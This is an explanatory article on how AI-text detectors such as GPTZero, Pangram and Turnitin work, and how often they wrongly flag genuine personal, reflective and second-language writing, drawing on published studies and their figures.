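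The perplexity gap between human and AI text was already small for some models in 2023. *Counter Turing Test (CT2)* (2023) compared human news writing with AI text on the same topics. Average perplexity was 46.8 for human text and 43.5 for AI text in the comparison with the model OPT, and 106.8 and 104.1 in the comparison with XLNet. Scores within each group varied so much that gaps of this size are useless for judging a single text. The gap for GPT-2 was much wider, at 143.2 for human text and 76.3 for AI text, but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

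In the same year, Bao and colleagues found that average log-probability recognised Wikipedia-style passages by Llama 2 no better than chance (AUC 0.50), while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.88 on the same passages. Results like this give detector makers a good reason to move from plain to relative scores, but high perplexity then protects human writers less.

AI text usually has lower perplexity than human writing, but Dugan and colleagues found the opposite for one model. When they measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, human writing averaged 21.2 and text by a model called MPT averaged 66.9. Half of the MPT texts were generated with a setting that discourages repeated words, which probably raised the average. Text by GPT-4, which students were much more likely to use, averaged 13.4, below the human average.

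More recent papers mostly find that AI text still has lower perplexity than human text, though many of them use old models. Baidya and colleagues report that answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B had between 24 and 45 per cent of the perplexity of human answers. They call this a "polarity inversion", although it is the usual pattern. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found a narrower gap in 200 texts from a collection whose AI texts come mostly from a model called Bloomz. The human texts had an average perplexity of 40.0 and the AI texts 30.2, with wide variation in both groups.

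Creanga and Dinu also tested Binoculars, a relative detector that divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another. The AUC was 0.217, so when a human text was compared with an AI text, the human text looked more like AI more than three quarters of the time. This reversal may be real, or it may be a scoring error. As *DACTYL* notes, Binoculars gives human texts higher scores, so the sign must be flipped if high scores are meant to indicate AI. If it wasn't flipped here, the true AUC would be 0.783, an ordinary result.

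Diffusion language models could weaken the perplexity signal more seriously. Most language models write one token after another and can't go back, but diffusion models start with noise and refine the whole passage over several rounds. Tarım and Onan found that the perplexity and burstiness of text from one such model, LLaDA, were closer to those of human writing. For widely used chatbots, the best recent evidence is van Nuenen's finding that GPT-5.4 lowered the perplexity of the personal stories it edited. This suggests that at least one modern model still tends to produce low-perplexity text, but editing a story isn't the same as writing an essay from scratch.

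The reversal may matter more for variation than for perplexity itself. GPTZero's early method treated large changes in perplexity from sentence to sentence as a sign of human writing. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that treats large swings in expected surprisal as a sign of AI. Surprisal and expected surprisal are different quantities, so both rules could work on average. But a student who alternates between strange anecdotes and stock reflections may well produce large swings in both, which would count as human under the first rule and as AI under the second. This remains a possibility, since there is no published case of such an essay.

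### One predictable passage

Reflective essays often have surprising material in one place and predictable material in another. The student nurse's story about the alarm may be full of odd details, while the final paragraph on lessons learned follows the usual formula. A detector that scores each passage separately, rather than averaging over the whole essay, can flag the final paragraph by itself.

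Suppose an essay has 1,000 tokens. The first 850 have an average surprisal of 3.6, and the last 150, where the student sums up what they learned from the experience, have an average of 2.0. The average for the whole essay is 3.36, which gives a perplexity of about 29. A simple detector that flags text with a perplexity below 20 would pass the essay. It would flag the last 150 tokens if it scored them separately, because their perplexity is 7.4.

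Short passages also produce more extreme scores by chance. With a standard deviation of 2 nats per token, as in the earlier example, chance would typically shift the average surprisal by about 0.06 nats for a 1,000-token essay and 0.28 for a 50-token passage. The larger shift changes the perplexity by about a third. Detector makers can allow for this by using a stricter threshold for short passages, but a threshold chosen for whole essays would flag too many short ones.

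A detector that checks more passages also has more chances to make an error. If it has a 1 per cent false positive rate for each passage and an essay has ten passages, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 9.6 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because passages by the same student tend to be similar, so the real figure for an average essay would be lower. It would still be higher than 1 per cent unless the detector always flagged either every passage in an essay or none.

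Whether this leads to an accusation depends on how the detector combines the results. Tarım and Onan describe an early version of GPTZero that calculated perplexity for each sentence, then fed those scores and the amount of variation between them into a small classifier. The contrast between the alarm story and the formulaic ending would have counted in the student's favour there. A detector that highlights each suspicious passage, or reports the share of the essay it considers AI-written, does not use that contrast to offset the flagged ending. The teacher would see a highlighted conclusion and might think that the student wrote the story and asked a chatbot to write the lesson.

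All of this follows from arithmetic and would be easy to test on essays written before ChatGPT. No published study seems to have measured how often a detector flags a single passage in an otherwise high-perplexity reflective essay.

### Classifiers that use other cues

A trained classifier uses whatever features separated the human and AI texts in its training data, and some of those features may have little to do with predictability.

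Creanga and Dinu tested a classifier of this kind based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 76.3 per cent of human-written scientific abstracts as AI. The abstracts came from a collection in which human text had higher perplexity than AI text, so low perplexity doesn't seem to be the main reason for the flags. The evidence is indirect, however, because they measured perplexity on a general sample, not the flagged abstracts.

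Creanga and Dinu suggest that the classifier responds to lexical diversity, which they measured as the share of a text's verbs that are distinct. Human texts scored 0.57 and AI texts 0.76. When they asked Mistral-7B to make AI texts sound more human, the score rose to 0.92 and the classifier still caught 95 per cent of them. That fits their theory, but the false positives fit it less well, since human texts had the lowest diversity. Formality may be a better explanation. When they plotted the classifier's internal representations of the texts, formal human writing appeared among the AI texts, while casual Reddit posts were separate.

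The cut-off was probably also part of the problem. The classifier had an AUC of 1.000 on scientific abstracts, which means it scored practically every AI abstract higher than practically every human one. Some cut-off must therefore separate the abstracts almost perfectly, even if it doesn't suit other genres. But Creanga and Dinu say they couldn't find a single cut-off that worked well, and one of 0.9999 cleared all the human texts but caught only 1.2 per cent of the AI ones.

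If this classifier responds to formality, an informal personal essay should be fairly safe from it. Dugan and colleagues' data show that other classifiers behave differently. The table gives the cut-off at which each of three classifiers flagged 5 per cent of the human texts in a genre. A high cut-off means that the most AI-like human texts in that genre got high scores. Because the classifiers use different scales, figures can only be compared within a row.

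| Classifier | News | Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts | Reddit posts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.310 | 0.695 | 0.997 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text (large version) | 0.070 | 0.459 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.298 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.007 | 0.219 | 0.371 |

RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model designed to fool it, is the worrying case for opinion and personal writing. A cut-off of 0.022 would limit false positives to 5 per cent on news, but would flag more than 5 per cent of human Reddit posts and film reviews, and probably far more. Even a cut-off of 0.99 would flag at least one human film review in twenty. Film reviews had the highest perplexity of any genre in Chang and colleagues' data, so this is probably the best available evidence that a detector can give high AI scores to surprising human opinion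 writing. It isn't conclusive, because the two papers used different samples and the reviews that RADAR scored highest may have been unusually predictable.

The classifier trained on ChatGPT text shows nearly the opposite pattern. It needed a very high cut-off for news and Wikipedia and a much lower one for Reddit posts and film reviews. This may be because it was trained on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. In Baidya and colleagues' cleaned version of HC3, 16,153 of the 23,363 questions came from Reddit. A classifier trained on thousands of Reddit answers labelled "human" will probably give similar writing a low score. A student has no way to find out whether their reflective essay resembles anything in a classifier's training data.

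High perplexity can make some classifiers less likely to flag a text, as it did in Chambers and Kelley's Reddit study. But the classifier in that study still flagged more posts from the group whose writing had slightly higher perplexity on average. Other features of those posts evidently outweighed this effect.

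## Do the detectors schools use today still rely on perplexity?

GPTZero went viral in January 2023, and many other companies then launched detectors, according to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023). At the time, GPTZero calculated perplexity with a version of GPT-2 and measured burstiness as the standard deviation of perplexity across a text's sentences, as *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes. The company dropped both measures that autumn. GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin now describe their detectors as trained classifiers, and none describes a rule that flags an essay for low perplexity.

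### Why the companies changed method

Barlow, in *Why Does My Writing Get Flagged as AI (When It's Not)?*, a page on GPTZero's website, describes the change as a move to deep learning, meaning large neural networks that learn their own features from examples. Turnitin (2024) says in a white paper that it chose a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because simpler models based on perplexity and burstiness miss subtler patterns. That choice affects more students than GPTZero's, since Turnitin's tools had over 70 million student users by 2024. Pangram also uses a transformer, and Emi and Spero (2024) argue in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that detectors based on word probabilities struggled with text from GPT-4.

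Pangram has made the fullest public case against perplexity. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, gives five objections:

- Language models memorise famous texts, so the Declaration of Independence has very low perplexity and looks like AI.
- Perplexity depends on which model does the scoring.
- Companies with closed models don't always reveal token probabilities, so a detector has to use a different model as a stand-in.
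- People writing in a second language tend to use commoner words and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity.
- A perplexity formula doesn't improve when it sees more data, while a classifier does.

Pangram sells a rival method, and by the time this article appeared, GPTZero and Turnitin had stopped relying on perplexity. The objections to perplexity also vary in strength. Memorisation matters for published work but hardly at all for a new reflective essay. Changing the scoring model may do little harm if the detector's maker resets the threshold. The objection about second-language writers is the most serious for schools.

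Better evidence comes from a test on text by recent models. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the company of the same name, compared detectors on 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each kind. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast wrote the AI texts. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Type | Essays | Creative writing | Product reviews |
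|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | relative | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.417 |
| Binoculars | relative | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.550 |
| RADAR | older trained classifier | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.338 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | older trained classifier | 0.256 | 0.493 | 0.444 |
| Pangram 3.1 | current trained classifier | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| GPTZero 4.1b | current trained classifier | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

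GPTZero ran this test, so its first place is weak evidence. But the commercial products beat the free detectors by a very large margin. On product reviews, a kind of opinion writing, Fast-DetectGPT did slightly worse than chance. The older classifiers did worse than the relative detectors on essays, so training a classifier isn't enough to make it accurate. The commercial products probably do well because their makers keep retraining them on text from new models.

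A classifier can detect predictable wording without calculating perplexity, as the one that Chambers and Kelley studied apparently did. Turnitin still says in its current FAQ that its classifiers detect differences in word probability between human and AI writing. Formulaic reflection may therefore still be more likely to be wrongly flagged than an idiosyncratic story, but none of the three companies has published figures on how strongly perplexity affects its scores.

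### How to build a trained classifier

To train a detector, a company starts with texts whose authorship it knows. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that few, if any, could be AI-written. More than half were reviews of businesses and products, and only 23,000 were student writing. GPTZero's training data includes 16 million news documents and 234,000 essays. Neither company lists reflective writing as a separate category.

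The next step is to produce AI texts that match the human ones. Emi and Spero ask a language model to suggest a title for a student essay, then to write an essay with that title and about the same number of words. They call the new essay a synthetic mirror. Without this matching, the classifier might learn only which topics or lengths are typical of AI text. They also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". Turnitin says in its white paper that its AI texts mirror human ones too, but gives less detail.

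Suppose the student nurse's story about the alarm was in the training data. Its title might be "A Mistake on the Dialysis Unit", which gives the AI the subject but not Mr Adeyinka, Denise or the hosepipe. The mirror would have the same subject and length, but probably fewer odd details and more stock lessons. After thousands of such pairs, a classifier could learn to treat odd details as human and stock lessons as AI. It would then be more likely to flag a formulaic version of the story than an idiosyncratic one. The effect may be smaller in practice, because Emi and Spero build some mirrors from the opening sentences of the human text, which pushes the AI towards the writer's style.

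During training, the classifier scores a text, and the training program compares the score with the correct label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features the classifier should use. Emi and Spero found that adding more examples stopped helping after about 40,000 per category, and accuracy never rose above 98 per cent. They suspect that most examples were too easy to teach the classifier anything new.

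Emi and Spero's solution was to retrain the classifier on its mistakes, a technique called hard negative mining. They ran the classifier on the whole pool of human documents and collected up to 10,000 false positives from each category. They then made a mirror of each one, added both the human texts and the mirrors to the training data, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until it stopped improving. By then, false positives on human texts kept out of training were about a hundred times rarer. They didn't do this for student writing because they had too few examples, and they acknowledge that the category probably has room for improvement. Similarly, GPTZero lets users dispute a result, then groups the disputed documents to find out what kinds of writing its training data lacks.

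Finally, the company decides how high a score must be to count as AI. Turnitin sets its thresholds to keep false positives below 1 per cent of human documents, and accepts that it will miss some AI text. GPTZero changes uncertain "AI" and "mixed" results to "human", because most users never choose a threshold and a false accusation can do serious harm.

### What the classifier has really learned

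Matching the texts removes only the differences the company thinks of. Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human text was all lower case, with stray spaces around punctuation, while the AI text had normal capitals and spacing. A classifier trained on this data could score very well by learning that correct capitals mean AI. GPTZero looks for such shortcuts with statistical methods and by hand, but a shortcut in tone or structure is much harder to notice than one in punctuation.

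Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested whether detectors learn signs of AI authorship or just the quirks of one dataset. They trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, chosen from a list that included vocabulary, readability and punctuation. The classifiers achieved F1 scores of 0.97 on one dataset and 0.80 on the other. F1 combines the share of AI texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The classifiers did much worse on writing or AI models unlike those in their training data.

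To find out why, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a verdict towards human or AI. The most influential features differed markedly between the two datasets. This makes sense given the human texts in each. Many in the first were fiction, and others were by people told to disguise their style. The second used sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. A feature that separates a Victorian novel from a chatbot's story may not separate a Wikipedia article from a chatbot's summary.

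These classifiers were far simpler than commercial ones, which are trained on much larger and more varied collections, so the results don't show that GPTZero or Turnitin fails in the same way. But Adam and colleagues acknowledge that tests on data similar to the training data are too optimistic and can't distinguish detectors that perform very differently on unfamiliar text.

Edwin Thomas, a machine learning engineer at GPTZero, told Barlow that the detector can make mistakes when writing "uses an uncommon style" unlike the text it was trained on, which could include very personal writing. This is almost the opposite of the usual warning about predictable prose. Thomas gave no figures, so it's unclear how often these mistakes happen.

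The evidence about formulaic writing is more direct. In May 2023, Turnitin reported in its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, that false positives were more common in the first and last few sentences of documents, where introductions and conclusions were often generic. It changed its detection method to reduce them but didn't publish figures. Turnitin still warns in its FAQ that false positives can occur in text with little variation in structure. A reflective essay that ends with standard lessons fits both descriptions fairly well.

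A classifier bases its verdict on a very large number of internal values, none of which corresponds to a reason like "too formal", so it is hard to tell students why their essays were flagged. GPTZero offers a partial explanation called Deep Scan, which estimates how much each sentence affects the verdict on the whole document. In a test on 100 documents, deleting the most influential sentences lowered the AI probability. Adam and colleagues say this shows at least a correlation, but not necessarily that those sentences caused the verdict. Even when Deep Scan identifies the right sentences, it doesn't explain what about them led the classifier to flag the essay.

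GPTZero also has a feature that points out patterns typical of chatbots, such as ideas in groups of three. This may help a student understand what AI writing looks like, but it doesn't establish that the classifier's result was based on those patterns.

### What the companies keep secret

Pangram's report gives the most detail about training, but it describes the model as a "slightly modified" transformer without explaining the modifications. The report also dates from 2024, and Pangram had reached version 4.1 by November 2026.

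Adam and colleagues state that GPTZero's architecture and training settings are proprietary. When a document is too long to process at once, GPTZero splits it into sections and combines their scores, but they mention the average, the median and the maximum only as possible ways of doing this. The choice could matter a great deal for a long reflective essay, because one formulaic section could determine the whole result if GPTZero uses the maximum but would probably make little difference if it uses the median.

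Turnitin doesn't disclose the score at which it labels a sentence as AI-written, though its white paper says the threshold varies from model to model. The white paper describes a version from December 2023, but Turnitin changed the architecture of its English detector in October 2026. The FAQ says this change improved accuracy where a text switches between human and AI writing, but it doesn't describe the new design.

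### What the labels mean

An AI score of 80 per cent means different things in GPTZero and Turnitin. In GPTZero, it means the classifier estimates an 80 per cent probability that the essay belongs in the "AI" category, while in Turnitin it means the classifier has labelled 80 per cent of the sentences it checked as AI. Neither score is the probability that the student cheated.

GPTZero classifies each document as human, AI or mixed. "Mixed" means the document seems to contain both human and AI text, not that the result is uncertain. GPTZero labels its confidence separately, as "uncertain", "moderately confident" or "highly confident".

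GPTZero's "AI" category includes a subcategory called "polished", for text that a person wrote and a language model then improved. One of the prompts GPTZero uses to create training examples asks only for better spelling and grammar. So a student who wrote every sentence of a reflection and had a chatbot correct it could get an "AI" result even if the detector worked as designed. In a test on 4,631 polished texts, GPTZero labelled 4,175 as polished, 247 as AI and 205 as human. Whether polishing counts as misconduct depends on the school's rules, so a teacher who sees "AI" needs to check which subcategory it refers to.

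Turnitin calculates its percentage from the sentences it classifies as prose, leaving out headings, lists and references. Its 2024 version scored overlapping passages of about five to ten sentences, then gave each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the passages containing it. The current version also scores sentences in context.

Since July 2024, Turnitin has replaced scores from 1 to 19 per cent with an asterisk and has not highlighted any sentences in those reports, because its tests found more false positives at low scores. If the classifier labels nine sentences of a 50-sentence reflective essay as AI, the teacher sees only an asterisk. If it labels one more, the teacher sees "20%" and ten highlighted sentences. According to the FAQ, results for documents of only a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", so a short reflection with a few formulaic sentences could get a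 very high score.

The percentage is also only a rough guide to how much AI text an essay contains. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays to Turnitin as an experiment. The score was often too high when AI had written between 15 and 40 per cent of an essay, and consistently too low when AI had written 70 per cent or more.

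Pangram's labels have changed. An older version used "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" as well as "Mixed". *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) combined all three into one "mixed" category, which treats doubt about who wrote an article as if it were evidence that a human and an AI both wrote it. Version 3.3 divides a text into passages and gives each one a label, a confidence level and a score for AI assistance. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counted every passage not labelled "Human Written" towards a book's AI percentage, so light assistance counted as much as complete generation. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) cautions that Pangram's percentages do not establish how much of a text is AI-written. It adds that the documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from the detector's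 scope.

Detectors can also disagree about the same text. The newspaper researchers used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the supposed AI articles as human, and 10 of the supposed human ones as AI or mixed. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

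A label also applies only to a particular version of a detector. GPTZero complains that researchers often test its detector without saying which version they used. Turnitin updated its English detector in February 2026 and again in October, and it doesn't recalculate old reports after an update, so the same essay could get a different score if a teacher resubmitted it.

### "Your essay was flagged for low perplexity"

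This explanation is still common. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) says that GPTZero uses perplexity and burstiness, although the company had stopped using them more than a year earlier. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* tells staff that the tool scores each segment by how many sentences it can correctly predict. The classifier described in Turnitin's white paper does not work this way, but the mistake is understandable because the FAQ refers to word probability. GPTZero's help page on perplexity probably adds to the confusion.

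In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says that many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is. That is a fair description of many free research tools, but it doesn't match how GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin describes its current product. Callison-Burch also mentions cues such as frequent em dashes and questions the writer immediately answers, which a classifier could learn whether or not the surrounding words are predictable.

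Believing that Turnitin relies on perplexity can mislead both sides in a dispute. A student might run a flagged reflection through a free perplexity calculator, get a high score and present it as proof that Turnitin was wrong. But Turnitin's classifier can flag a text with high perplexity, so the score doesn't contradict the flag. A teacher who tells the student that the essay had low perplexity is giving a reason that isn't in the Turnitin report. The teacher can accurately say only that the classifier rated some of the sentences as similar to AI writing, for reasons that neither of them can see.

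## How often is genuine personal writing flagged, and whose?

To measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, researchers need text that was certainly written without AI. For personal writing, the best source is application essays from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Recent commercial detectors have flagged between almost none and about 3 per cent of these essays, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a flag. Detectors from early 2023 sometimes did far worse, and people still quote those results as if they applied to the detectors schools use now.

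### Application essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words, on topics such as their background, their reasons for applying and their plans for public service. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers count every flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 as a mistake. They used GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, both trained classifiers. The table gives the lowest and highest flag rates among the three years.

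| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

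An admissions office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" label would almost never have accused an honest applicant. If it had also acted on "mixed", it would have accused nearly one in eight of the 2022 applicants. For GPTZero, going from the strictest reading to the loosest raises the share of essays flagged roughly tenfold. On these essays, "mixed" was wrong much more often than "AI", though it may well be a milder accusation.

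The applicant rates are higher because each applicant had several essays that could be flagged. If errors were independent across essays, a rate of 2.8 per cent per essay would give 13.2 per cent of applicants at least one flag in five essays. The actual figure was 11.9 per cent, and the other rows come similarly close. If Pangram or GPTZero persistently mistook a few people's style for AI, those people would have received most of the flags and the applicant rates would have been much lower. In this data, the false flags seem to have been spread across many writers. A student who hands in five reflections in a year therefore runs several times the risk of being falsely flagged at least once as a student who hands in one.

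The 2022 applicants had the highest rate in every row. A few of them may have used earlier AI writing tools, or ChatGPT on the last day, in which case some flags were correct and the true error rate is a little lower. The essay question may also affect the rate. When Isley and colleagues left out one question, whose wording later changed, the strictest 2022 rate fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent of applicants. Judging by the paper's standard errors, that is a difference of only about five people, so it could easily be chance.

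These rates apply to text that Isley and colleagues cleaned before running the detectors, removing essay questions, headers, personal details and stray formatting from each file. Across six years of applications (2020 to 2025), the cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. Many of the 865 were probably written after ChatGPT's release, so some of the original labels may have been right. Still, a teacher who uploads a file with the assignment question at the top could get a different label from one who uploads only the student's words.

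GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its detector, but journalists got broadly similar results for undergraduates. For their Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) used a public records request to obtain essays that applicants had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022. They ran a random sample of 500 through GPTZero and another commercial detector, Copyleaks. The detectors flagged 1 to 2 per cent, or about five to ten essays. In some cases the detector reported near-total certainty, so a high confidence score doesn't rule out a mistake.

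Medical school applicants did slightly worse. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) used GPTZero to score 1,000 personal statements from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. GPTZero put the probability of fully human authorship below one half for 2.7 per cent of them. The share it would have labelled "AI" or "mixed" was presumably smaller, because GPTZero picks the most probable of its three categories. An essay with probabilities of 0.45 for human, 0.30 for AI and 0.25 for mixed would still be labelled "human".

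Spies and colleagues expected human probabilities close to 1 for statements written before ChatGPT, but the median was 0.83. An admissions officer who saw "17 per cent chance of AI involvement" beside an applicant's name might take it for weak evidence of cheating, even though it was the typical result for an honest applicant.

In the same study, Spies and colleagues scored 1,000 "Failure" essays from the 2021–22 cycle. The school had asked applicants to describe a time when they had been unsuccessful, so these essays are even closer to a reflective assignment. The article doesn't report how many had a human probability below one half. In 2023–24, the "Failure" essays had a human probability about 9 percentage points lower than the personal statements, after adjusting for applicants' characteristics. Applicants could use ChatGPT by then, so the gap may reflect more AI use, more false positives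 or both.

In November 2023, Cumbo, Williams and colleagues ran a much smaller test with an older version of GPTZero, reported in *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?* (2025). They checked five statements that doctors had written before ChatGPT when applying for specialist training. GPTZero labelled two of them "likely a mix" and marked about a third of their sentences as AI. Another detector, Winston AI, rated all five as 100 per cent human. Five statements are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the results show that detectors can give different results for the same genuine writing.

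Cumbo and colleagues also tested ten excerpts from well-known novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. GPTZero rated all ten "likely human" and flagged none of their sentences. A plain perplexity detector should have had trouble with at least the older ones, since famous texts tend to have very low perplexity. GPTZero stopped using perplexity around that time, which may explain the result, but its training data may also have included the novels as human examples.

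### Reviews and blogs

Application essays are mostly about the writer's own life. For opinion writing, the best recent figures come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020 in six genres and had four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write matching versions. For each detector and genre, they chose the cut-off that best separated the human texts from the AI ones. The table gives the share of human texts that three commercial detectors flagged at those cut-offs.

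| Genre | Average length in words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Reviews have the highest rates overall, but they are also the shortest texts, so it's hard to tell whether opinion or brevity is the cause. The blog results suggest it is brevity, because blogs are first-person writing, often about everyday life, and the three detectors hardly ever flagged them, even though they averaged only 199 words. But the test included only 200 blogs, and a detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a true error rate of about 1.5 per cent.

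On texts under 50 words, GPTZero flagged 3.0 per cent of Amazon reviews, 3.3 per cent of restaurant reviews and 1.7 per cent of blogs. Pangram flagged 1.9, 2.5 and 0 per cent respectively. Few reflective essays are this short, but a weekly post on a class discussion board might be.

The cut-offs were chosen on the same texts used to measure the errors. This usually makes a detector look better than it is, but it may have made Pangram look worse on reviews because the chosen cut-offs were extremely low. A restaurant review was flagged if its Pangram score was at least 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1 per cent and GPTZero flagged 0.7 per cent.

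These results may also be too good. Jabarian and Imas took their human texts from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews. Pangram was trained on many reviews, and if some of the test reviews were among them, it had already been trained to label them human. This is less of a problem for the admissions essays, because they came from confidential files or a records request. They are also closer to what students write.

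### People writing in a second language

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports the most alarming false positive rate. The researchers tested seven detectors in March 2023: GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.ai, Sapling, Crossplag, and detectors from Quill.org and OpenAI. The human texts included 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, which test-takers had posted on a Chinese forum by 2020. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2 per cent of these essays. Eighteen were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The detectors flagged an average of 5.2 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

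Predictability seems to explain much of this. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity, measured with GPT-2 XL, than the other TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to make them sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose and the average flag rate fell to 11.8 per cent. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays, perplexity fell and the flag rate rose from 5.2 to 56.7 per cent.

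So the detectors were more likely to clear a learner's essay after an AI had rewritten parts of it. Van Nuenen found the reverse, that recent models lowered the perplexity of the stories they edited. The two studies gave the models different instructions and different kinds of text. The learners' essays probably began with a narrow vocabulary, which ChatGPT widened, while van Nuenen's stories already contained plenty of unusual wording for a model to remove.

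The TOEFL essays were probably opinion writing, although Liang and colleagues don't print the questions. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, a study of writing assessment, quotes instructions for TOEFL writing tasks. Students had 30 minutes to answer a question on a controversial topic, list arguments on both sides and make their own opinion clear. If the 91 essays answered questions like that, they followed much the same template as the opinion essays students write at school, but under time pressure and in a second language.

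Liang and colleagues also tested 70 American college admission essays, and the detectors flagged almost none of them. The standard admission questions reproduced in the paper ask applicants to recount a setback, reflect on a belief they have questioned or describe a period of personal growth. The essays were presumably by native speakers, who had months to revise them, and 60 of the 70 came from a web page of essays that had helped someone get into college, so they were probably more distinctive than an average applicant's. The comparison therefore can't show that detectors flag opinion writing but not reflective writing.

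The vocabulary experiment is better evidence about genre because it changed each essay's wording but kept the task and, presumably, the opinions much the same. The new wording alone removed about four fifths of the false flags, so these essays were flagged much more for their common words than for expressing opinions.

All of this describes detectors that are now more than three years old. Quill and OpenAI took their free checkers offline in the summer of 2023 because of inaccuracies, KQED reported. But similar figures still circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review about medical students, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7 per cent for non-native English speakers in six experiments, against 3.2 per cent for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native speaker is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation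 over a single submission. The rate for non-native speakers is so close to the one from March 2023 that it probably reflects detectors of the same generation, and it is a poor guide to how current ones perform.

Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in current detectors and found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had submitted English test scores, though they give no separate figures for these groups. Judging by the rates and standard errors, GPTZero's strict label flagged only about 30 applicants in the three years before ChatGPT, too few to rule out a moderate difference, such as a doubled risk. A gap as large as the one from 2023 would still have been obvious. The international applicants were also unusually proficient in English, since they were applying to a competitive graduate programme taught in it, and a first-year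 student still learning the language may be at greater risk.

An older version of GPTZero showed the opposite pattern. *Detecting Generative AI Usage in Application Essays* (Natarajan, Sánchez Hanno and Gittelson, 2024) used it to score 15,149 essays, presumably all written by humans, that young people from around the world had sent to a talent programme in early 2022. The study used known human and AI essays to convert GPTZero's scores into probabilities. The average estimated probability of AI authorship was 0.21 for applicants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, 0.09 for those from sub-Saharan Africa and 0.08 for those from the Indian subcontinent.

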